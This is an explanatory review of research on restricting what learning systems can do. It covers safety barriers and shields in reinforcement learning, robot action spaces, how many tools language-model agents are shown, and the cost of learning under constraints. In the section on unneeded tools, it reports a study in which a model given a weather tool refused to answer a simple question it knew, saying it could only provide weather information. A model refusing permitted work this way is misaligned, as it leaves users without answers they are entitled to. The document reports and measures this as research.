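They tested this with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, on two simulated tasks. The first was to balance a pendulum without letting it lean more than 1 radian (57 degrees) from upright. The barrier started with a poor model of the pendulum, with the mass and length both 40% too high, and the model was improved with data during training. With barriers, both algorithms quickly came close to the best possible reward and never left the safe region. Without barriers, they sometimes learned equally good policies, but more slowly and less reliably, and they broke the limit badly during training.

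In the second task, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in heavy traffic and had to save fuel. With both algorithms, the barrier kept the cars at least 2 metres apart, while almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster and got more reward with the barrier than without it. DDPG also did better with the barrier, but it did not learn a good policy in either case.

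The limit was a safety measure in both tasks, and the improvements included faster learning, higher typical final reward and fewer accidents. DDPG's result in traffic shows that a barrier can prevent collisions without making the learner competent. The comparison has the same weakness as the grid worlds, because the learners with barriers had a model of the machine and the others did not. Cheng and colleagues credited the faster learning to the way this model guided exploration.

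*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared adding a safety filter during training with adding it only afterwards, in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone. A controller trained without the filter has never experienced its corrections, so they often make it perform worse once the filter is added. Training with the filter improved performance because the controller learned to account for the corrections. This is a reason for engineers who already plan to use a filter to switch it on during training.

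Yang and colleagues combined a barrier filter with a reward for staying away from danger, and compared the combination with each alone and with neither. They argue that a filter alone may restrict exploration too much, and the robot may never learn caution from it. A reward alone doesn't stop unsafe actions, and its effect depends heavily on how much weight the designer gives it. They report faster learning and safer exploration with the combination, both in navigation tasks and on a humanoid robot. The robot learned in simulation and then climbed real stairs without the filter. The reward may account for part of the speedup because it gives feedback at every step, while collisions are rare.

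Yang and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for filtering by using a formula for continuous time instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step. Because a simulator moves in discrete steps, the formula can produce a small error, but they proved that this error vanishes as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to a hundredth of a second short enough.

A barrier may not limit anything in practice. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* tested a learned filter on six simulated tasks, with three runs per task.

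In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter worked for balancing a pole on a cart and for flying a quadrotor, where $h$ stayed positive on average. It was also supposed to enforce a speed limit on two simulated running robots, but never did. The lowest value of $h$ per episode stayed near −7.8 for one robot and −18.8 for the other throughout training. Comparing learning speed with and without the filter on those two robots would in effect compare two unrestricted learners.

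### Choosing what a robot's commands control

Robotics researchers more often restrict actions for convenience than for safety. A policy can directly set the torques, or turning forces, that a robot arm's motors apply. Or it can choose a target, such as a position or speed for each joint, and let a conventional controller calculate the torques. The controller rules out many erratic movements that an untrained policy would otherwise try.

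In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained more than 250 agents with 13 such control spaces. The agents learned in simulation to reach a point or push a box, and the best policies then ran on a real arm with seven joints. The table gives success rates for the five basic control spaces. The other eight are variants in which the policy chooses a change to the target instead of the target itself.

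| What the policy controls | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | 100% | 64% | 40% | too unsafe to run |
| Joint positions | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% |
| Joint velocities | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Gripper position | 99% | 25% | 100% | 57% |
| Gripper velocity | 100% | 43% | 99% | 73% |

Agents learned reaching fastest with torque control, the least restricted option. With the same amount of training, they did not learn pushing reliably under torque control, and the policies that did emerge were too jerky to run near a table without damaging the arm. This fits the idea that restrictions matter more in harder tasks. In simulated pushing, agents also learned faster with velocity control than with position control.

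The results for joint positions show why restrictions should not all be treated alike. A policy that can set any joint position may command the arm to move across its whole range in one step. When policies set joint positions, every step broke a limit on the arm's motion, such as its maximum acceleration. When they set joint velocities, no steps broke a limit in the reaching task, but 66% did in the pushing task.

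Velocity control helps by adding fast corrections as well as by shrinking the search. The policy made 60 decisions per second, while the controller updated the torques 120 times per second in simulation and 1,000 times on the real arm. A torque policy running at 60 decisions per second could not make those corrections. The inequality for a subset of policies therefore doesn't strictly apply here, and a "restricted" robot may do some things better than an unrestricted one.

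Aljalbout and colleagues also tested a true safety limit, the real arm's rate limiter, which keeps commands from changing too abruptly. When they added it to the simulation, learning became much worse. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A rate limiter's effect also depends on the previous command, which these agents could not observe. They therefore trained without the limiter and used it only on the real arm.

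*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) compared four control spaces for an arm with a camera on its wrist. In simulation, all four led to success rates of 98% to 100% at picking up a block, but the results on the real arm were very different. In the table, "jerk" measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and lower values mean smoother motion.

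| What the policy controls | Picking success, real | Median jerk while picking | Median distance pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities | 100% | 16.0 | 40.5 cm |
| Changes in joint position | 100% | 52.6 | 10.4 cm |
| Changes in gripper pose | 42% | 26.9 | 5.0 cm |
| Gripper velocity | 0% | 24.6 | 0.0 cm |

The picking figures come from only 12 trials each, but a gap between 12 successes and none is unlikely to be chance. Azimi and colleagues suggest that gripper commands fail because the software has to convert them into joint movements, and small errors in its model of the arm add up. The commands were again chosen for convenience, and the gain was in performance and smoothness on the real arm. Commands that performed better were not always safer. Joint velocity commands produced the longest pushes but also a median of 8 collisions per pushing trial, compared with none for commands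 that changed joint position.

In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained over 500 models to imitate human demonstrations and tested them in more than 13,000 runs on real robots. Policies that predicted changes in position did better than those that predicted absolute positions. On a single arm, average scores were 88 to 96 for changes in position and 69 to 85 for absolute positions, depending on the model and on whether it controlled the joints or the gripper. These models never explored, so a shorter search can't explain the gain. Some of the benefit that reinforcement learners get from a well-chosen action space probably also comes from an easier function to learn.

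### Small steps and hard cut-offs

The size of each movement can matter as much as its type. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to insert pegs, screw in table legs and fit drawers. They mainly relied on starting episodes from many different situations, for example with the peg already in the gripper or half in the hole, but they also found that small movements were critical for stable learning. With large movements or commands for absolute positions, the arm swung wildly and learned nothing.

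Yin and colleagues reduced the movements further for the real robot, especially vertical ones, so that the gripper would not press too hard on objects. They made this change gradually, after the policy had learned the task, because a sudden change could have destabilised it. Simply capping the movements did not work and could make training collapse. For a similar reason, they left torque limits out of the simulation and applied them only on the real robot, to protect the hardware.

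Together with the rate limiter, these cases suggest that the form of a limit affects learning as much as its strictness. If an engineer scales every command down, a larger command still produces a larger movement, so the learner can tell commands of different sizes apart. Cutting commands off at a maximum makes all commands above it produce the same movement, so the learner can't tell which of those was better.

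Two of the safety limits that Yin and colleagues added made the real robot more reliable without hurting its performance on the tasks. They halved the range of the wrist joints in simulation so that the policy would not learn to twist the real wrist until it triggered a safety stop. They also surrounded the simulated wrist camera with an invisible buffer to discourage movements that might hit it. The small movements in early training were meant to make learning possible at all, rather than to improve safety.

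### Learning on a real robot in under an hour

The robot arms that learned by trial and error in these studies did so in simulation, where a crash wastes only computing time. The case for restricting actions is strongest when training on the real machine. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) did this in two stages in *SLAC*, using a wheeled robot with two arms.

In the first stage, the robot practised without a task in a rough simulation that took less than 20 minutes to build. It earned reward for learning a varied set of short behaviours, each of which mainly affected one thing, such as the direction of the camera, the position of the base or contact with a table. It lost reward for large or sudden movements, collisions and excessive force. This training produced a decoder, a network that turns a choice of behaviour into a series of motor commands.

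In the second stage, the real robot learned tasks such as wiping a whiteboard or sweeping rubbish into a bag, but it could choose only among the behaviours in the decoder, so the penalties from the first stage now restricted what it could do. This restriction was approximate because the penalties had made dangerous behaviours unlikely without ruling them out, and because the real world differed from the simulation.

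Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three other methods on four tasks, with ten test runs per task. Each method that trained on the real robot had 50 minutes per task. The totals below cover all four tasks.

| Method | Successful test runs | Safety violations in real training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 of 40 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the real robot | 0 of 40 | 45 |
| Simulation, then further training on the real robot | 9 of 40 | 130 |
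| Simulation only | 8 of 40 | none possible |

SLAC did much better on both counts. However, its restrictions served both safety and convenience, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The behaviours in the decoder also lasted longer than single motor commands, so the robot had fewer decisions to make, and the learning algorithm was new. Learning slowed whenever Hu and colleagues removed the separation between behaviours, the longer duration or the new algorithm. They did not test a version without the safety penalties. The penalties plausibly explain the small number of violations, but there is no direct evidence that they made learning faster.

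Hu and colleagues also note that if the decoder passed every motor command through unchanged, the robot could in principle learn anything its body allows, but far more slowly. With a fixed set of behaviours, it learns quickly but may be unable to perform tasks that need finer movements. They suggest that such tasks might require adjusting the decoder during training on the real robot, which would also loosen the restriction that kept the robot safe.

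## Do language-model agents do better with fewer tools?

A robot that learns by trial and error starts out knowing almost nothing, so removing useless actions saves it a lot of blind search. A language-model agent has usually finished its training before anyone connects it to a particular calendar or database, and it can guess what a tool is for from its description. If a shorter list of tools helps such an agent, it is probably because the agent makes fewer wrong choices rather than because it learns faster.

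### How a model sees its tools

A language model receives a description of each tool as text. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool for searching GitHub, the code-sharing site. The tool's definition has a name (`search_repositories`), a one-sentence description and a list of inputs: the search query and two optional settings for sorting the results. The definition follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted standard for connecting models to outside services.

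The agent then works in a loop:

1. The agent software puts the tool definitions and the user's request into the model's context, the text that the model can read at once.
2. The model writes a call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the whole context again and either writes another call or answers the user.

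The model therefore reads every definition again in every round, and as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, this uses tokens even if the model never calls the tool. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a list of over 300 tools that took up about 30,000 tokens. An average task needed 12 rounds, so the list alone came to about 360,000 tokens per task. Longer definitions fill the context with fewer tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) describes a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens.

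An agent can also choose the wrong tool more easily from a long list, especially if the names are similar. One widely used test set contains `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. Developers often shorten the list. For example, GitHub's API has over 600 operations, but its MCP server offers only 51 tools.

### Accuracy as the list grows

Mastouri and colleagues cite losses of 7% to 85% as tool lists grow. These figures come from *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), which started with 858 requests and added irrelevant tools at random. The shortest lists had 49 tools on average and the longest 741. The correct tool appeared at different positions, and a program checked the form of each call without running it. The table gives each model's best and worst accuracy on the simplest set of requests, across all list lengths and positions.

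| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 2% |
| Mistral-large | 94% | 0% |

The range of 7% to 85% leaves out Mistral-large, which did even worse. Part of the loss comes from the correct tool's position in the list rather than the list's length. On the longest lists, the accuracy of one small model, BitAgent-8B, varied from 12% to 57% depending only on that position. Many of the errors were malformed calls or invented tool names, which suggests that some models were struggling with long inputs in general, not only with choosing between tools.

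Long tool lists don't affect every model this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about equally well at all list sizes in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026). But *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that tool-selection accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. With Alibaba Cloud tools, the list no longer fit in the context once it reached 752. When a search program first picked out 15 candidates, accuracy stayed at 81.6% even with 3,616 tools.

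In a test of only ten tasks, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that adding tools did not hurt an agent that saw every tool definition until the definitions no longer fit in its context window. That agent solved nine tasks with 42 tools, nine with 200 and none with 2,000. An agent that wrote code to call the tools solved ten, nine and nine at the same three sizes, and used far fewer tokens.

### Choosing which tools to show

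A program that shortens the list can make two kinds of mistake. If it shows too many tools, the model may choose badly, and if it shows too few, the correct one may be missing. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{listed}).$$

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both factors in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*. A simple search ranked 370 tools by how well they matched each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from a list of the top-ranked tools. The list had one tool, five tools or an adaptive length. For the adaptive list, a small program went down the ranking and decided after each tool whether to stop. Repantis and colleagues trained this program by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $\log_2(N/K)$ for including the correct tool in a list of $K$ out of $N$ tools. With 500 tools, the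 reward is about 7.4 for a list of three and 2.3 for a list of 100.

| List | Correct tool listed | Chosen when listed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive (2.2 tools on average) | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Five-tool lists gave the best overall result, although Claude chose less accurately from them (87.1%) than from adaptive lists (93.1%). That difference exaggerates the effect of list length because the two figures cover different requests. The five-tool list included the correct tool for 23 harder requests where it ranked second to fifth, while the adaptive list missed it for more than a third of those. Both lists always included the correct tool for the 78 requests where it ranked first. On those requests, Claude chose correctly 96.2% of the time from the adaptive list and 94.9% from the five-tool list,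 a difference of about one request.

Babu and Iyer (2026) propose a stricter filter in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. Instead of looking for tools that sound relevant, causal minimal tool filtering works out which tool the agent needs next. Each tool $i$ has a set $R_i$ of things the agent must already know or have done, and a set $E_i$ of things the tool provides. If $s$ is what the agent has so far, using the tool changes it as follows:

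$$s \;\to\; s \cup E_i \quad \text{if } R_i \subseteq s.$$

The filter searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the first one. After each step it searches again. Suppose a user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The tool for updating events needs the appointment's ID, which the agent must first get from the tool for searching events. So the filter shows only the search tool, then only the update tool. It never shows the tools for creating or deleting events, though both sound relevant.

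Babu and Iyer compared six filters on 102 simulated office tasks, with 100 tools and four models.

| Tools shown | Average number per step | Success | Wrong choices per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| All that the agent could use now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
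| Whole shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Next tool in the chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

The agents did worse with the five best keyword matches than with all 100 tools. As with action masks, a shorter list helps only if it keeps the right option. The last filter's success is also less impressive because the filter solves the planning problem, leaving the model no choice of tool and only the inputs to fill in. To do this, the filter needs the goal and an accurate description of what every tool requires and provides, which Babu and Iyer supplied but real systems often lack.

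Li and colleagues found that a simpler filter can make agents solve far fewer tasks. They tested agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, such as a messenger and a shop. Gemini 3 Flash solved 55% of the tasks with all the tools listed, but only 13% with the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, and 28% with 60 tools. When it could search for tools while working, it solved 37%. Claude Opus 4 fell from 42% to between 11% and 26%.

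The results probably differ from the cloud study's mainly because each request in that study needed only one tool. In *ComplexMCP*, sending a message may first require finding the recipient's ID and unblocking the contact, and the tools for these steps don't resemble the request. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools, so an agent with a fixed list of 30 can't complete them, and a low score may mean only that a tool was missing.

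### Restricting a coding agent to code

A coding agent usually has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and for running commands. A single tool that runs code can do nearly all of this. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested whether agents do better with only that tool. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on 93 computational tasks, such as analyzing a data set, and on 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, which involve fixing a problem in an existing software project.

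Each agent attempted every task three times with each of three tool sets:

- the agent's normal tools
- a command line and tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them
- a single tool that runs Python and command-line code and keeps its memory between calls.

The table compares the code-only agents with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was the command-line set for computation and the normal set for repairs. The costs are adjusted for some of the differences in caching, a discount the provider gives on text it has recently processed.

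| Task and agent | Success rate (percentage points) | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) | −15.8% | −2.7% |
| Repairs, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) | +26.0% | +39.9% |
| Repairs, Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The restriction clearly saved money for Claude Code on computation, where 85 of 93 tasks became cheaper, and for Codex on repairs, where 76 of 100 did. Codex's small saving on computation could be due to chance, as could the rise in Claude Code's average cost on repairs, where only 44 of 100 tasks became cheaper.

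Yang and colleagues traced the extra cost for Claude Code to two causes. Without an editing tool, it had to write a small program for each file change, and the extra output grew with the amount of editing. It also spent more on tasks it failed. On the 49 repair tasks it usually solved with all three tool sets, the extra cost fell from 14.4% to 4.1%, although it still produced 44% more output.

With code only, Codex saved money because it combined several operations in one program. It made 17.1 tool calls per repair task instead of 22.9, with almost the same number of model calls. It also printed less unneeded text. The 99th percentile of tool output length fell from about 40,000 characters to about 17,000.

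Having fewer tools did not always save money. Codex's repairs cost 4.8% more with the command-line set than with its normal tools. Codex's editing tool cannbe turned off, so Yang and colleagues could only tell Codex in the prompt not to use it. Codex almost always complied. Logs from 110 repair runs contain 4 uses of the tool in the code-only condition, compared with 344 under normal conditions.

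The comparison is useful because it keeps the agent software the same. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that on one software task, with no MCP tools attached, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as a coding agent called pi. Someone comparing different agents could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of their tools.

Restricting agents to code is like removing duplicate buttons from a game, because code can do nearly everything the removed tools did. Unsurprisingly, success rates hardly changed. The restriction also does little for safety, because an agent that can run code can still delete files.

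### When a tool does harm

Even one unneeded tool can lower a model's score. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools and 63.5% correctly with one related but unnecessary tool, such as a lookup service for astronomical data.

The models often failed even when they didn't call the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it used the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Before it had a weather tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool as a limit on what it should answer. Adding one sentence of instructions raised its score to 64.4%, which shows that the model still had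 the knowledge and that its propensity to use it had changed.

Using a tool can also lower accuracy. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school maths problems, most of them with added distracting text. The models scored higher when they reasoned in writing than when they used a calculator, by 14 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 16 for Qwen3-32B and 33 for Qwen3-4B. The gap was about as large on the original problems, so the distracting text was not the main cause. The gap was at most 2.5 points on questions about written passages, where the models had tools for searching the text.

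Zhang and colleagues divided the gap into three parts by adding the elements of tool use one at a time. First the models wrote in the format for tool calls but had no tool. Then they could call a tool that returned nothing useful, and finally they had the real tool. For Qwen3-4B on the maths problems, the changes in accuracy were

$$-0.6 - 54.2 + 21.4 = -33.4 \text{ points.}$$

They interpret the middle figure as the loss caused by the calling procedure, which they call a "tool-use tax". That figure is probably too high, since a calculator's useless reply can mislead a model and a working calculator's would not. If so, the gain from the real tool is too high by the same amount, and the total is unaffected.

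### Better use or faster learning?

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a trained model uses the tools it is given, without updating its weights. They therefore provide almost no evidence that a shorter tool list speeds up learning.

Few experiments seem to have restricted tools during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes training a small model on 304 tasks that drew on 28 MCP servers, each with its own group of tools. The model first saw only an index of servers, then could ask for the names of the tools on one server, and finally for the full definitions of the tools it wanted. Gupta and colleagues report large gains over ordinary reinforcement learning, but they also had the model write code to call its tools and replaced a single overall score with a detailed marking scheme,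 so the headline gains come from the combination. The model could also still request any tool, so the method only delayed access.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes a method that removes tools from only some training attempts. The model tries each question both with and without tools, which reveals whether it needed them. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose by an average of 1.85 points and tool calls fell by 18%. Both figures describe the trained model, not its learning speed. Penalizing tool use is a riskier way to reduce calls, since *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

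Constrained decoding restricts a model's tokens instead of its tools. While the model writes a tool call, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. This is an action mask applied to the vocabulary. The mask prevents misspelled tool names and missing brackets, but the model can still choose the wrong tool.

How much constrained decoding could help depends on how often a model makes malformed calls. In *ComplexMCP*, Llama 3.1 8B made 6.5 malformed calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and all four Claude models made practically none. Constrained decoding could help the Llama model a lot but would hardly change the others' results. If engineers also used it in training, a model might never learn to write valid calls without it, much as the masked agents in µRTS wasted moves once their mask was removed.

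### Do better models still need short lists?

Several results suggest that stronger models gain less from having fewer tools. With all 100 tools visible, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 48% of Babu and Iyer's tasks, and the strictest filter raised this to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved all of them either way. When Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse as the list passed 300, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 performed largely as well as before.

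Saving tokens is a more lasting reason to keep tool lists short. The filter cut Claude Sonnet 4's token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task, though the model's success rate had no room to improve.

Other problems don't disappear as steadily. When Paturi and colleagues gave models a single unneeded tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about a third fewer correct answers, but GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, was almost unaffected. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), access to tools lowered Gemini 3's score on simple questions by 11.49%. A model's tendency to overuse tools, or to treat them as a limit on what it may answer, seems to depend on how its developer trained it as well as on its general ability.

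Better models may also need less help from specialised tools. Yang and colleagues recall that in 2024, purpose-built coding tools raised an agent's score on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points compared with a plain command line. Later, an agent written in about 100 lines of code, with only a command line, solved over 74% of a human-checked version of the benchmark.

In a similar example, Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon even with a harness (software that gave them extra help), while Claude Fable 5 finished the game with vision alone. Because the model changed too, the comparison can't show that removing the harness helped, and Fable 5 might have finished faster with it.

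## When do constraints slow learning or rule out the best behaviour?

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route crosses a loading bay and takes three correct choices in a row, while the long route goes around the bay and takes five. The robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 per step, so the short route is worth 7 points and the long one 5. At each step, the robot chooses from six actions. A safety mask then forbids entering the bay and removes some useless actions, leaving two actions per step, one of which follows the long route.

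If the masked robot picks actions at random, each attempt has a 1 in $2^5$, or 1 in 32, chance of finding the long route. Without the mask, each attempt has a 1 in $6^3$, or 1 in 216, chance of finding the short route and a 1 in $6^5$, or 1 in 7,776, chance of finding the long one. The table shows the average value of the best route the robot has found so far, with a value of zero if it has found none.

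| Attempts | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The masked robot is ahead for about the first 265 attempts and behind after that. More practice can't raise its score above 5 points, because no allowed route is worth more. An engineer who stopped both runs after 200 attempts would see only the mask's benefit.

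Whether the lost 2 points matter depends on why the bay is off limits. If forklifts could hit the robot there, the short route looks better only because the reward leaves out the danger. If the bay is empty and the mask is too broad, the robot loses 2 points per delivery with no gain in safety.

### Shields that block good actions

A shield that wrongly blocks safe actions can also rule out the best route by accident. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a shield blocks 2% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, a 50-step route has a $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, chance of staying open. The learner can often find another route, but practice won't reopen the original one if the shield makes the same errors every time.

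*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes safety checks that are designed never to approve a dangerous action but may reject a safe one. A typical check works out every state that could follow from an action, with generous allowances for disturbances, and approves the action only if all of those states are safe. With wider allowances, it rejects more safe actions. In the extreme case, a self-driving car might learn only to stand at the side of the road. A check that has time to verify only one or two actions causes a similar problem, because the learner has almost no alternatives to compare.

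### Rules that the learner has to discover

The robot's engineer knew the rule and could use it to shrink the search before training began. If nobody knows the rule, the learner has to discover it by breaking it, so the constraint gives it more to learn.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, whenever the learner makes a catastrophic mistake, it stores the state and action in a table, and a shield blocks that combination from then on. In a toy environment, learners with this table earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than learners using PPO, a standard algorithm, without the table. The advantage was largest when several learners shared a table or one learner faced a series of tasks.

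The method works only if states recur exactly, the table fits in memory and the learner finds out at once which action was the mistake. The last condition is hard to meet. When a car skids into a wall, the crash may have become unavoidable several seconds earlier, in which case blocking the car's final action would not prevent the next crash. A neural network could replace the table and recognise dangers in new states, but it might also block safe actions or let the learner repeat an old mistake.

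### How much extra experience does safety take?

Theorists study unknown limits using *constrained Markov decision processes*. The learner has to maximise its total reward, $V_r$, while keeping a second total, $V_c$, which measures safety, at or above a threshold $b$:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \ge b.$$

Because this limit doesn't rule out specific actions in advance, the learner has to discover from experience where a policy's actions lead and therefore whether the policy meets the threshold.

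Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much experience this takes if the learner has a simulator that it can query about any action in any state. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall in reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs

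$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ samples if it may miss } b \text{ by } \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ if it may not miss } b \text{ at all.}$$

The smaller number is the same as for a problem with no safety limit. In the larger number, $\zeta$ is the widest margin by which any policy can clear the threshold. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

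The extra factor comes from a buffer. The learner's estimates contain errors, so it has to aim $\Delta$ above the threshold. It can do so by following the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of its runs. Total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this lowers the average by at most $\Delta/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep that loss below $\varepsilon$, the buffer must be no larger than $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$, and the learner has to estimate safety to within that amount. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the factor $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$.

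With $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin $\zeta$ is at most 100. The strict guarantee takes about 100 times as many samples as the loose one if the safest policy clears the threshold by 10, and about 10,000 times as many if the margin is 1.

In the same formulas, a known mask reduces the number of actions, so removing 16 of 20 actions in every state cuts the number of samples needed to a fifth. An unknown limit does not reduce the number of actions, and if the learner must meet the limit exactly, the buffer requires extra samples.

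Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that the same split holds for learners without a simulator, which have to reach each state by acting. With episodes of $H$ steps, these learners need about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are acceptable and $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ if none are. The strict guarantee covers the learner's final policy, not everything it does in training.

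The number of limits matters much less than the margin. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) derived an upper bound on the number of samples needed for learning. If small violations are acceptable, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a 5% chance of failure, going from one limit to 100 raises it by about 21%.

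A learner needs experience to find a safe policy even when there is no reward to learn about. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) describes problems where every reward is zero and the probability of a bad outcome must stay below a limit. In the worst case, any learner that reliably finds an exactly safe policy needs a number of samples proportional to $SA/((1-\gamma)\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the available safety margin.

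### Starting from a policy that is already safe

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proves a more encouraging result for a learner that first explores without any reward and must then be able to find a good policy for whatever reward it receives. With high probability, the learner can stay within a safety limit throughout exploration and still need no more experience than the best unconstrained methods, up to constant factors.

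The learner begins with a policy that an engineer knows to be safe, such as an existing rule-based controller, and proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the safe policy with a few random deviations, which the policy's safety margin can absorb, and builds a model of the environment.
2. For every other policy, it adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted safety cost. If the sum is under the limit, with room for random deviations, the policy counts as safe.
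3. It runs the safe policy about which the model is most uncertain, again with a few deviations, and updates the model.
4. It repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is small.

The proof assumes that the starting policy stays below the limit by a known margin, and that every limit the learner will face leaves some room. Huang and colleagues note that a learner without prior information can't avoid violations, because it hasn't yet learned what is dangerous. Their limit also applies to a policy's average cost, so a single run may exceed it.

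These results are compatible with the much larger numbers for strict safety. The ratio between the two formulas of Vaswani and colleagues doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so for a fixed problem it is also a constant factor, though possibly a huge one. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) accordingly lists the starting policy's safety margin as one factor in how much experience safe exploration takes. Huang and colleagues also compare against a more demanding baseline, since a learner that must prepare for any reward has to explore widely even without a safety limit. "Nearly no additional" experience therefore applies to a learner with a safe start and a comfortable margin, and is little guide to how much a learner needs if it starts from nothing or has to operate close to the limit.

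### Masking, replacing and projecting

How an engineer enforces a limit also affects learning. Suppose a car may currently steer only between −1 and 0.2, and the learner selects 0.8. A mask would have prevented that choice. *Replacement* swaps the 0.8 for a safe action, either a random one or a fail-safe such as braking. *Projection* picks the nearest safe action, which is 0.2. The barrier filters used on robots are projections.

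Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs each, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. None of the protected learners broke the limit, while the unprotected ones still did at the end of training. Protected learners started with higher rewards and learned about as fast as the unprotected ones or faster.

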